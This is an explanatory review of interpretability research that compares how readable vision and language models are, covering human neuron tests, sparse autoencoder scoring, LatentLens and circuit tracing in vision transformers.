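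Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with ones from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer. The weakly activating pictures were still shown, so people could rule out the new photograph that resembled them.

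In the original comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above what people achieve by elimination than ResNet-50's. The small differences that seemed to favour convolutional networks may therefore come from the task, at least for this pair.

### Scoring neurons without people

Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Suppose one new photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.35 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3 and −0.05, so the program favours the first photograph by a margin of 0.35. It converts the margin into a probability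 of choosing correctly and averages this over 20 trials per neuron.

These scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across neurons and 0.98 across models. The researchers then selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested neurons in each of two models. A new group of 236 participants found the high-scoring neurons easier than random neurons and the low-scoring ones harder.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 image models. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.55, so InceptionV1 may be readable partly because it isn't a very good classifier. During the training of a single network, the average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then likewise declined as the network became more accurate. The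 researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors, for colours and shapes, and later replace many of them with more complex ones.

The best neurons had similar scores in nearly all models. The models differed mostly in their worst neurons, and in some a large group of neurons scored barely above chance. Neurons in wider layers generally scored higher, as we would expect if a shortage of neurons forces features to share them.

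The program performs the same task as the human participants, so it may have the flaw that Colin and colleagues found. It also gives higher scores to neurons when the images that activate them most look alike. The high-low frequency detectors respond to microphones, hummingbirds and MP3 players, which hardly resemble one another, so they might score poorly even though researchers can explain them well.

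Even so, this is the best evidence that the early vision successes were unrepresentative. InceptionV1, the image model that researchers studied most closely, is also the most readable of 835 by this measure. It would be a mistake to treat it as typical, though the range of scores doesn't suggest a sharp divide between it and the others.

### Why vision transformers seem more polysemantic

Researchers often report that vision transformers have more polysemantic neurons than convolutional networks. One likely reason is that the axes of a transformer's residual stream have no special status, whereas InceptionV1's ReLUs make features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Bereska and Gavves point out that an axis without special status can mix several features even when there are as many axes as features.

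Suppose a model represents "dog" as the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "grass" as (0.7, −0.7). Both have the same value on the first axis, so anyone who looks at that axis alone will find that it responds to pictures of dogs and pictures of grass, and will call it polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and someone who looked along those two directions would find one feature on each. The first axis looks polysemantic because it doesn't line up with the features, not because the model has run out of room or its features are hard to understand.

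We would expect a smaller difference inside the MLPs, where the axes have a special status. This fits Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine models, which took its vision transformer neurons only from the MLP blocks and found them nearly as predictable as those of convolutional networks. But the evidence on polysemanticity is still patchy. The recent paper *SPICE* presents a method for separating the different things a neuron responds to, and claims that it allows the first systematic comparison between the two kinds of network.

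Readability also varies among convolutional networks trained on the same images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that neurons in ResNet18 were more polysemantic than those in larger and wider networks. A more extensively trained version of ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the standard one, and a sparsity penalty made neurons more specific.

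Despite these differences, the two architectures learn many of the same things. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found that features in both progress from abstract patterns in early layers to objects in late ones, although the predictions of vision transformers depend much less on fine detail. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found a progression from colours through textures to objects in ResNet-50 and several vision transformers, with objects appearing somewhat earlier in the transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that vision transformers also learn edges and curves. In its blind ratings, people found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than individual neurons in every layer.

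Understandable visual features are therefore not limited to small convolutional networks. But the objection is partly right about circuits, because the curve circuit would have been much harder to read without convolution. A person can view the weights between two neurons in a convolutional network as a picture. In a vision transformer, which patches exchange information depends on the image, so the weights alone don't show where a neuron's input comes from.

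These comparisons all involve images, yet how readable the neurons are depends on the architecture, the width of the layers and the training. InceptionV1 and a language model such as GPT-2 differ in architecture as well as in the kind of data they process, so even if InceptionV1's neurons are easier to read, we can't conclude that images are easier than text. Similarly, if researchers struggle to interpret a vision transformer, the difficulty might come from the architecture rather than the images.

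### Recent vision transformers

Colin and colleagues removed some of these confounds by comparing only vision transformers and using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Five of the six models were in the same size class, and the sixth was smaller. Two learned from ImageNet's category labels, two from captions, and two from images alone. The 377 participants included in the analysis gave about 13,400 responses in two tasks.

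In the first task, people studied nine photographs that activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in them, and an optimized image. Then they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, with no second photograph to rule out. The researchers covered between 500 and 1,300 features per model, chosen for their importance in classifying a fixed set of 559 ImageNet pictures.

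A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the picture lies below its average activation. A click on a spot with stronger activation than 90% of the picture is halfway from the 80th percentile to the 100th, so it scores 75. This puts features that cover small and large areas on the same scale.

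In the second task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Learned from | Locating the feature | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
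| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could locate features well above chance in all six models, including those trained without labels or captions. Training with captions made no consistent difference. CLIP scored almost the same as DINOv3 for locating features, and SigLIP almost the same as DINOv2. Joseph had expected CLIP to be more interpretable than DINO, but these results suggest that this depends on the version of DINO. The vision transformer trained on ImageNet's categories was more interpretable than CLIP here, the reverse of another idea she had mentioned.

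That second comparison may be unfair to CLIP, because the researchers chose features that were important for classifying ImageNet pictures, which is what the two supervised models had learned to do. Someone who thinks readable concepts come from language could also object that people chose and named ImageNet's categories. But if human concepts in the training signal made features readable, it would be odd for captions, which contain many more of them, to give no advantage over pictures alone.

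The best predictor of interpretability was how small an area a model's features were active in. Across the six models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well people located features, and it also predicted how well they described them. Colin and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 because its training encourages local features. Six models are too few to establish a cause, and a feature confined to one spot is easier to point at. But how local a model's features are has no obvious connection to language, and developers could try to change it through training. Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between interpretability and performance on standard vision tests, but they could have missed a moderate one with so few models.

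### How much the viewer contributes

Some people suspect that image models look easy to interpret mostly because humans are so good at interpreting pictures, not because the networks themselves are especially interpretable.

The experiments partly support this. In the test with covered squares, people did nearly as well without knowing anything about the neuron as they did with reference pictures. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts on convolutional networks and lay participants, so ordinary eyesight seems to be enough for their task. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and could not tell how the participants had done it.

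People's sense that they understand a model's features is also unreliable. Of the six models, they were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet they agreed least about what those features were and did worst at locating them.

But good eyesight can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did little better than guessing until they had reference pictures. They needed information about the neuron, and its responses had to be regular enough for that information to help. The curve circuit is even stronger evidence, because the hand-written weights worked, and being good at seeing curves doesn't tell anyone which weights will produce a curve detector.

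The objection also applies to text. Researchers label a language model's features by reading passages that activate them, and a fluent reader sees at once that ten passages are all legal disclaimers or all sarcastic. Someone who doesn't know the language would miss the pattern, even though the model and its activations would be the same. Reading takes years of practice and then feels effortless, much like recognizing objects.

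So we can't discount the vision results because people are good at seeing while treating their skill at reading as a point in favour of language models. Joseph's argument depends on a fit between language and human concepts, which is a fact about readers as much as about models. Reading may help people more than seeing does, or help with more of the features that matter, but we can't tell from these experiments because they tested people only on image models.

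## Images and text compared under the same methods

Those experiments tested people only on image models. Researchers have also scored language models, first neuron by neuron and later with sparse autoencoders. Most of these scores can't be compared directly with the results on images, though some look as if they can.

### Single neurons in language models

Olah, who had worked on InceptionV1's circuits, later studied language models at Anthropic, where single neurons turned out to be a much worse starting point for interpretation. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) measured how many neurons a person could make sense of. Raters from the team spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each of five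 ordinary language models with one to 64 layers, and about 35% met this standard.

Results from vision models had given researchers reason to expect more progress on language models. Goh and colleagues had judged 76% of their sample of CLIP neurons interpretable, and the first few layers were the best-understood part of InceptionV1. But the researchers made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any language model, despite a lot of effort.

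Another disappointment came in 2023, when GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons scored low. To test each explanation, a language model used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on new text. A low score can therefore also mean that GPT-4 gave a bad explanation of a neuron that a patient person would have understood.

The 35% figure is also less reliable than it looks. One rater judged about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak activations. This difference between raters is about half the gap between these models and CLIP. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one meaning at its strongest activations and several at weaker ones.

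Their main experiment is more useful for the language claim. They replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP with one they called SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its softmax:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

If a feature uses one neuron, with activations (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU leaves it almost unchanged. If a feature is spread over four neurons, with activations (1, 1, 1, 1), each shrinks to a quarter. This favors representing a feature with a single neuron. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%, with roughly the same performance. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers had to add a rescaling step after SoLU to keep performance up, and they found signs that this step let other features remain in small activations, where they are harder to find.

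With the same training text, one change to the architecture moved the score by 25 points, more than half the gap between the ordinary language models and CLIP.

Earlier researchers may also have judged neurons too harshly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and use the neurons directly to trace circuits. But sparsity only means that few units matter at a time, so a person may still be unable to say what each neuron stands for.

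### Sparse autoencoders on text and on images

Sparse autoencoders made researchers more optimistic about interpreting language models. Researchers first used them to find features in small transformers that represent things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology, and soon scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

In 2024, a researcher applied the same method to a CLIP vision transformer and posted the results on a forum. The autoencoder received one vector per ImageNet picture, taken from the class token, an extra token that the model uses to summarize the picture. It found features for France, taxidermy and animals eating other animals, and about 26 features were active per picture on average. Visitors to a website could try to guess a hidden picture from its active features alone. One commenter thought this guessing game was the best result in the post because nobody could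 call it cherry-picked.

The commenters were surprised that it had worked so easily. About a million data points were enough, while even small language models usually got a thousand times as many. One commenter said images seemed much easier to interpret than text, and wondered whether this was true of vision in general or only of image datasets.

The second possibility looks more likely. ImageNet is a narrow collection, in which more than a tenth of the categories are dog breeds, so a short list of features can describe much of it. The vast majority of the autoencoder's features fired rarely and without any visible pattern. The data points also differ, since a class token summarizes a whole image while a language model has a vector for each token of text.

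In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied the image models DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet. They trained a simple classifier on the autoencoder's features in place of the original activations. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP, rose by less than a point for DINOv2 and fell from 80.1% to 78.3% for ResNet. On paintings, cartoons and sculptures of the same objects, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 75% to 66%. The features keep most of the information a classifier needs, but classification accuracy doesn't show whether people can understand them.

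For a test closer to human concepts, the researchers used WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet took its categories. They listed the ImageNet classes that activate a feature, found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them, and calculated what share of that category's classes were on the list. If a feature responds to three kinds of whale and the whale category has four, its coverage is 75%. A feature for whales and trumpets would score close to zero, because only a huge category contains both.

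Of 491,520 features across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 had coverage above 99%, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. In one late layer, the features with full coverage included ones for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. The autoencoders clearly did better than random directions, though only about one feature in a thousand passed 99%. A feature that responds to a single class gets full coverage automatically, and the measure doesn't count features for colours, textures or anything else WordNet doesn't use to sort objects.

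In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) forced a feature to a high strength and recorded which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched to the picture. In a quarter of one late layer, they could steer CLIP towards about 550 words with features but only about 50 with neurons. Much of this advantage comes from there being more features than neurons, since the share of units that gave precise control was similar for both, about 10 to 15% in the deeper layers.

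### A written explanation for every visual feature

None of these tests asks whether someone can put a visual feature into words and use the words to predict when it fires. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the test of GPT-2's neurons to do this for images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on an image model's vectors for individual patches.
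2. Divide each picture into a grid of 16 squares and have LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each square.
3. Give a language model, Gemma, the descriptions for five pictures that activate a feature strongly, with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and have it write a one-sentence explanation.
4. Give Gemma that explanation and the descriptions of ten new pictures, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random, and have it predict the activation in all 160 squares.
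5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, Gemma described one feature as responding to green vegetation, especially the texture of leaves and grass, and its predictions of the feature's activations then had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values.

The researchers applied this to DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, using three image sets: birds, a hundred ImageNet classes and the general collection Caltech101. They trained three kinds of autoencoder, each with 12,288 features: the standard ReLU and TopK versions, and matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this 100 times. They scored up to 200 features for each of the 27 combinations of model, image set and autoencoder.

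They also calculated a monosemanticity score, which comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are, according to a different image model. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Features active per patch | Explanation score | Monosemanticity score |
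|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89 to 99% of the variance, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the features make sense. The two measures of interpretability also rank the autoencoders differently, with matching pursuit the best of the three on one and the worst on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues found strong correlations between only three pairs of their measures, and only one of those was in the expected direction. They conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that a vision autoencoder is interpretable.

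Part of the disagreement may come from how the monosemanticity score is calculated. The formula given adds up the similarity of every pair of pictures, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature, and divides by the number of all pairs in the dataset. A feature that fires at full strength on ten identical pictures out of 1,000 and nowhere else scores 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. A feature that fires at half strength on everything scores about 0.1 if the pictures have an average similarity of 0.4. The formula gives higher scores to features that fire often, which would put matching pursuit last however clear its features were.

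The autoencoders in the first two rows of the table are also unusual. The TopK version used about 2,460 features to rebuild vectors of only 384 or 768 numbers, and the ReLU version used about 6,100. With so many active features, sparsity hardly limits how the autoencoder can rebuild a vector, and there is little reason for each feature to have its own meaning. Only the matching pursuit version was sparse in the sense language researchers normally mean, so its score is the most informative.

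To check the explanation score, the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the squares. The score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so Gemma was using what the descriptions said. They also gave 16 people the same task on two matching-pursuit features, one for branches and one for water. Gemma did better than the average person on both, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 and 0.88 against 0.63. Across 14 pictures, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features were easy to name, so the comparison can't show that the score works for obscure ones.

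Autoencoder features scored higher than DINOv2's original units in the final layer, 0.35 to 0.28. The comparison is much weaker in earlier layers, because the researchers had to leave out more than a hundred original units whose true and predicted activations were both zero.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A list of features can score well without describing the model well, and the most direct evidence comes from text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%.

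They then trained autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, the weights that determine when a feature fires stayed random. In the mildest version, each direction could change, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above.

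To score the features, GPT-4o-mini described each one from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.50. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and the mildest random version scored 0.87. The two also scored similarly on finding a single feature for a given concept (0.72 and 0.69) and on changing one fact without disturbing others (0.72 and 0.73).

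That version is not fully random, though. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which gives it a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. The strictly random versions did worse on several tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder, and when the firing weights were random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So trained features are better than random ones, but the usual scores are poor at detecting a serious handicap. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not sparse autoencoders as such.

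These doubts therefore apply to text at least as much as to images. Olson and colleagues tried random directions on DINOv2, which were an easier baseline to beat because no part of them was trained. A partly trained baseline might come much closer to the real features in an image model too.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

Researchers have used two tests from language research on both text and image models. In the first, a language model predicts how strongly a feature fires, and in the second, it judges only whether the feature fires. Chiaburu and colleagues quote a score of about 0.15 on the first test for autoencoder features in a text model. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used the second test to score features from image models on artificial faces, tissue samples and satellite pictures.

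| Test | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the feature fire? | about 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Does the feature fire? | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.71 |

Images are easier to interpret by the first test and text is easier by the second, but neither row is a fair comparison. Models of protein sequences have also scored about 0.63 and 0.66 on the first test, and hardly anyone would conclude that proteins are easier for people to read than English.

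The text and image scores came from different raters. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the text score of 0.15, while a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters produced the image score of 0.35. When Chiaburu and colleagues switched to a version with 2 billion, the score for the same autoencoder and the same images dropped to 0.20, which removes three quarters of the apparent lead over text.

The explainer also reads the actual passages in the text test, whereas in the image test it reads descriptions from LLaVA, which the researchers had told to describe only textures, shapes and colours. A feature for Brazil would probably score badly under those instructions, even if a person could recognize it at once.

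The explanation score also depends on the dataset. With the same image model and type of autoencoder, it was 0.35 on birds and 0.20 on Caltech101. The second row of the table compares specialist images of tissue and satellite views with text from ordinary web pages. It also compares different statistics, since the text score is an accuracy and the image score is an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of active cases that are found.

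The layout of the pictures can affect the results, and the better layout can differ between datasets. Meissen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 wrote better labels for faces when it saw the examples in two grids than when it saw them one by one (59.9% against 56.1%). For tissue samples, showing them one by one worked better (69.6% against 67.9%). Choosing the examples that activated a feature most strongly helped with faces but hurt with the other two datasets. One feature for pale staining in tissue fired most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but would mislead anyone trying to name the feature.

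The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking even if everything else is equal. Suppose an autoencoder scores 0.80 on an image model and 0.75 on a text model.

| Baseline | Baseline score, images | Baseline score, text | Gain, images | Gain, text | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | images |
| partly random autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.15 | text |
| single neurons | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 | images |

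All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how well someone can predict the features, the second how much the autoencoder gained from full training, and the third how much it improves on neurons. The claim about language models mostly concerns the first. But if a partly random autoencoder gets nearly the same score, that score is weak evidence that anyone has found the features the model uses.

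None of these studies holds the raters, labels, baselines, dictionary size and type of data constant across images and text. A study that did would train matched autoencoders on an image model and a text model of similar size and architecture, show the same people pictures from one and passages from the other, and include partly random versions of both models. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained on CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions often learn separate features for each. A comparison within CLIP would therefore leave many features without a counterpart.

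Joseph and colleagues came closest to a matched measurement when they counted how many autoencoder features are active at once in CLIP and in GPT-2. An image patch activated 3 to 14 times as many features as a text token, which suggests that images are harder to break down into a few parts. But CLIP's class token, which summarizes the whole image, activated about as few features as a text token in the early layers. The result therefore depends on whether a patch or a whole image is treated as the equivalent of a word, and researchers would have to make that choice even in a perfectly matched experiment.

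## Whether tools made for text understate vision models

Researchers developed the logit lens, activation patching and circuit tracing on language models, and only later tried them on image models. If one of these tools gives poor results on an image model, the model may be hard to understand, or the tool may not suit it. One way to find out which is to read the same activations with a tool designed for image models.

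### Matching a picture to words in context

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) did this for visual tokens, the vectors that represent a picture inside a vision-language model. Two older methods read a visual token by finding its closest match in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens compares it with the directions the model uses to score possible next words, while EmbeddingLens compares it with the input embeddings, which represent vocabulary tokens before the first layer processes them. Both methods have only one fixed vector for each vocabulary token, and many of those tokens are fragments of words.

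Inside the model, however, a word's vector changes from layer to layer as it takes in information from the rest of the sentence. The new method, LatentLens, therefore compares visual tokens with words in context:

1. Run about three million short descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model.
2. Store the vectors for their words at eight different layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer.
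3. Give the vision-language model a picture and take the vector of one visual token at any layer.
4. Find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, whichever layer they come from, and report their words and the phrases around them.

In an invented example with two dimensions, a patch from a photograph of a clock tower has the vector (0.6, 0.8):

| Compared with | Vector | Cosine similarity |
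|---|---|---|
| input embedding of "clocks" | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| input embedding of the fragment "ry" | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", layer 8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

EmbeddingLens would return the meaningless "ry", while LatentLens would return "clocks".

To measure readability, the researchers sampled 100 patches for each model and layer and used GPT-5 as the judge. It was given the picture, with a red box around the patch and its neighbours, and the five words a method had returned. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture. On 1,020 cases that the researchers also judged, GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 84% of the time.

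Across 15 vision-language models, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. The researchers built nine of these models themselves by training only a small network to connect a language model to an image encoder. In the one that connected Llama 3 to DINOv2, 77% of the tokens were interpretable with LatentLens and 7% with the logit lens. Both tools were applied to the same activations, so the difference must come from the tools.

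The older tools seem to fail because they compare visual tokens with the wrong kind of vector. Even before the language model's first layer, visual tokens were usually most similar to word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The logit lens also predicts which word should come next instead of what the current token represents. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

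The logit lens is also unreliable in the early layers on text, so its failure on images is partly due to a general weakness of the method, which people could mistake for a property of images.

### How much of the picture the words capture

The test is lenient, since one loosely related word out of five is enough to pass. But when Krojer and colleagues applied it to a connecting network that had barely begun training, only about 12% of tokens passed, so leniency can explain only a small part of the 68%. Some models also scored far below that average. Two of the larger existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, scored only 33 to 35%, so the paper's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model studied is too strong.

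Some of the unreadable tokens may carry no information about the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that about 40% of visual tokens are nearly the same whatever the picture shows. When they removed the largest such group, about 30% of all tokens, from the model LLaVA-1.5, its average score on a range of tests rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. LatentLens could read roughly 55 to 62% of the tokens in this model, close to the 60% that carry information about the picture, though the two sets of tokens may not be the same.

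Fan and colleagues also applied a much stricter test. They took the tokens for patches inside the box around a labelled object and checked whether the object's name was among the input embeddings closest to each token. The name appeared for about 2% of the tokens as they entered the language model and about 10% after the seventh layer. A patch of a dog's ear that matched "fur" would fail this test but pass the one GPT-5 applied. The stricter test also relies on input embeddings, which LatentLens shows to be a poor reference, so 10% is probably too low, while 68% is generous.

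Neither figure shows whether people could read an image model without language. These visual tokens are inside a language model, and the connecting network learned to produce them by helping that model write captions. When Krojer and colleagues instead trained the network to help answer whether an object was at the "top" or "bottom", the share of readable tokens fell from 72% to 38%. The words that still matched were generic ones, such as "upper" and "background". Training on language therefore helped make the tokens readable in words.

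The DINOv2 encoder was never trained on captions, yet its tokens were about as readable as CLIP's. It must have provided information that the connecting network could match to words. But the models using DINOv2 wrote worse captions, with an average quality of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for those using CLIP or SigLIP. So a model can have readable visual tokens and still miss much of what is in the picture. Krojer and colleagues also didn't test whether the readings predict what the model does, which would require changing the activations.

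A better example of a tool making vision look opaque doesn't involve a language model. Researchers usually interpret a visual feature by looking at the whole pictures that activate it most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also showed the single patch and the class for which each feature was most active. Features in early layers had seemed uninterpretable, but most made sense when viewed as patches. One detected L-shaped corners, for example, which would be hard to guess from a set of unrelated photographs.

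### What carries over from text to images

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and activation patching need little change to work on a vision transformer. The difficulties come from differences in how language and vision models pass information between positions, how they divide up their input and what they output.

Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. Changing the fifth token of a sentence leaves the activations for the first four unchanged, which narrows down where an effect could have come from. In a vision transformer, every patch can take information from every other patch, so changing one corner of a picture can affect the activations for every patch after the first attention block.

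Pictures also have many more positions than the short sentences that researchers use to study circuits. In a sentence of 15 tokens with causal attention, information can pass between 120 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself. In a picture of 256 tokens with two-way attention, it can pass between 65,536. A graph that is barely readable for the sentence would be unreadable for the picture, unless researchers combine positions or leave out most of the connections.

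Words are natural units for a reader, but image patches are squares whose edges don't follow the edges of objects. The L-shaped corner detector responds to a corner only when it fits within one patch, not when it is split across several. Its behaviour is regular once we know where the grid lines are, but it might seem unreliable to someone who expected it to find every corner.

When researchers remove part of a language model, they can measure the damage by comparing the probabilities of all the words in its vocabulary before and after. An image classifier scores only a fixed list of classes, so *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the score for one chosen class instead.

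### Changing one thing in a picture

Activation patching on text needs only a one-word edit, such as replacing Mary with John, but the choice of words determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognize political leaders in general, because both names activate those equally.

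To attempt an equally clean edit to a photograph of a zebra, we have to trace the animal, cut it out and have another model fill the hole with plausible grass (inpainting). The stripes, legs and outline all disappear together, so we can learn which components respond to the zebra, but not which of them respond to its stripes.

An easier way to corrupt an input is to add random noise, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that this can fail even in language models. If the noise is slightly too weak, the model still gives the right answer. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces the whole picture with a related one, for example a picture of a puppy with one of a goat. Both pictures are realistic, but they may also differ in background, pose and lighting.

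Two recent studies make cleaner comparisons by testing narrower questions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips pictures horizontally, which reverses the answer to a question about left and right while keeping the same objects. The researchers kept only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, so that mistakes couldn't distort the comparison. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the same picture and changes the prompt. With a picture of a blue banana, for example, one prompt would call for the colour in the picture and the other for the colour bananas normally have.

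The second method edits text, so it has the precision of a text edit. It can show how a model chooses between what the image shows and what it learned in training, but not how it recognized the banana. Researchers can therefore make controlled comparisons with images, but they need a different method for each kind of question. In text, replacing a word works for a wide range of questions.

### Circuits in vision transformers

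Żukowska and colleagues used the inpainting method to find circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLPs, like those researchers had found in language models. For each class, they took 128 pictures that the model classified correctly and made copies with the object removed. They then went through the connections one at a time, replacing each one's value for the original picture with its value for the copy. If the score for the class hardly changed, they left that connection out of the circuit.

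In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the remaining circuits classified pictures of their own class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best of the faster methods borrowed from language research needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Here too, a tool made for text made a vision model look more complicated than necessary.

Żukowska and colleagues also tested circuits by using them to change what a model does. Goh and colleagues had shown that writing a word on a picture can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits involved in this error in a similar model, OpenCLIP, and suppressed the activity associated with the writing. This cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same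 size didn't have this effect.

The circuit found for a class depends partly on the pictures used to find it. When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different pictures, the overlap was 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67. The researchers think the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognize each class.

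The edit also hides anything the model learns from the background, because the background is the same in the original and the edited copy. If the model recognized zebras partly from the savannah, the circuit wouldn't show it. Like the GPT-2 circuit for repeated names, these circuits show which components pass information to each other, but not what the information is.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces features instead. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers. For a feature u and a later feature d, they estimated the importance of the link as

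$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here m is the score of the chosen class compared with the average class, and u′ is the median strength of feature u. Suppose a feature for green has a strength of 3 in a picture and a median of 1. If each unit of the green feature raises a feature for green apples by 0.5, and each unit of the green apple feature raises the score by 2, the link between the two features has an importance of (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 2 = 2. The method starts with the most important features in the last layer and works backwards through the strongest links.

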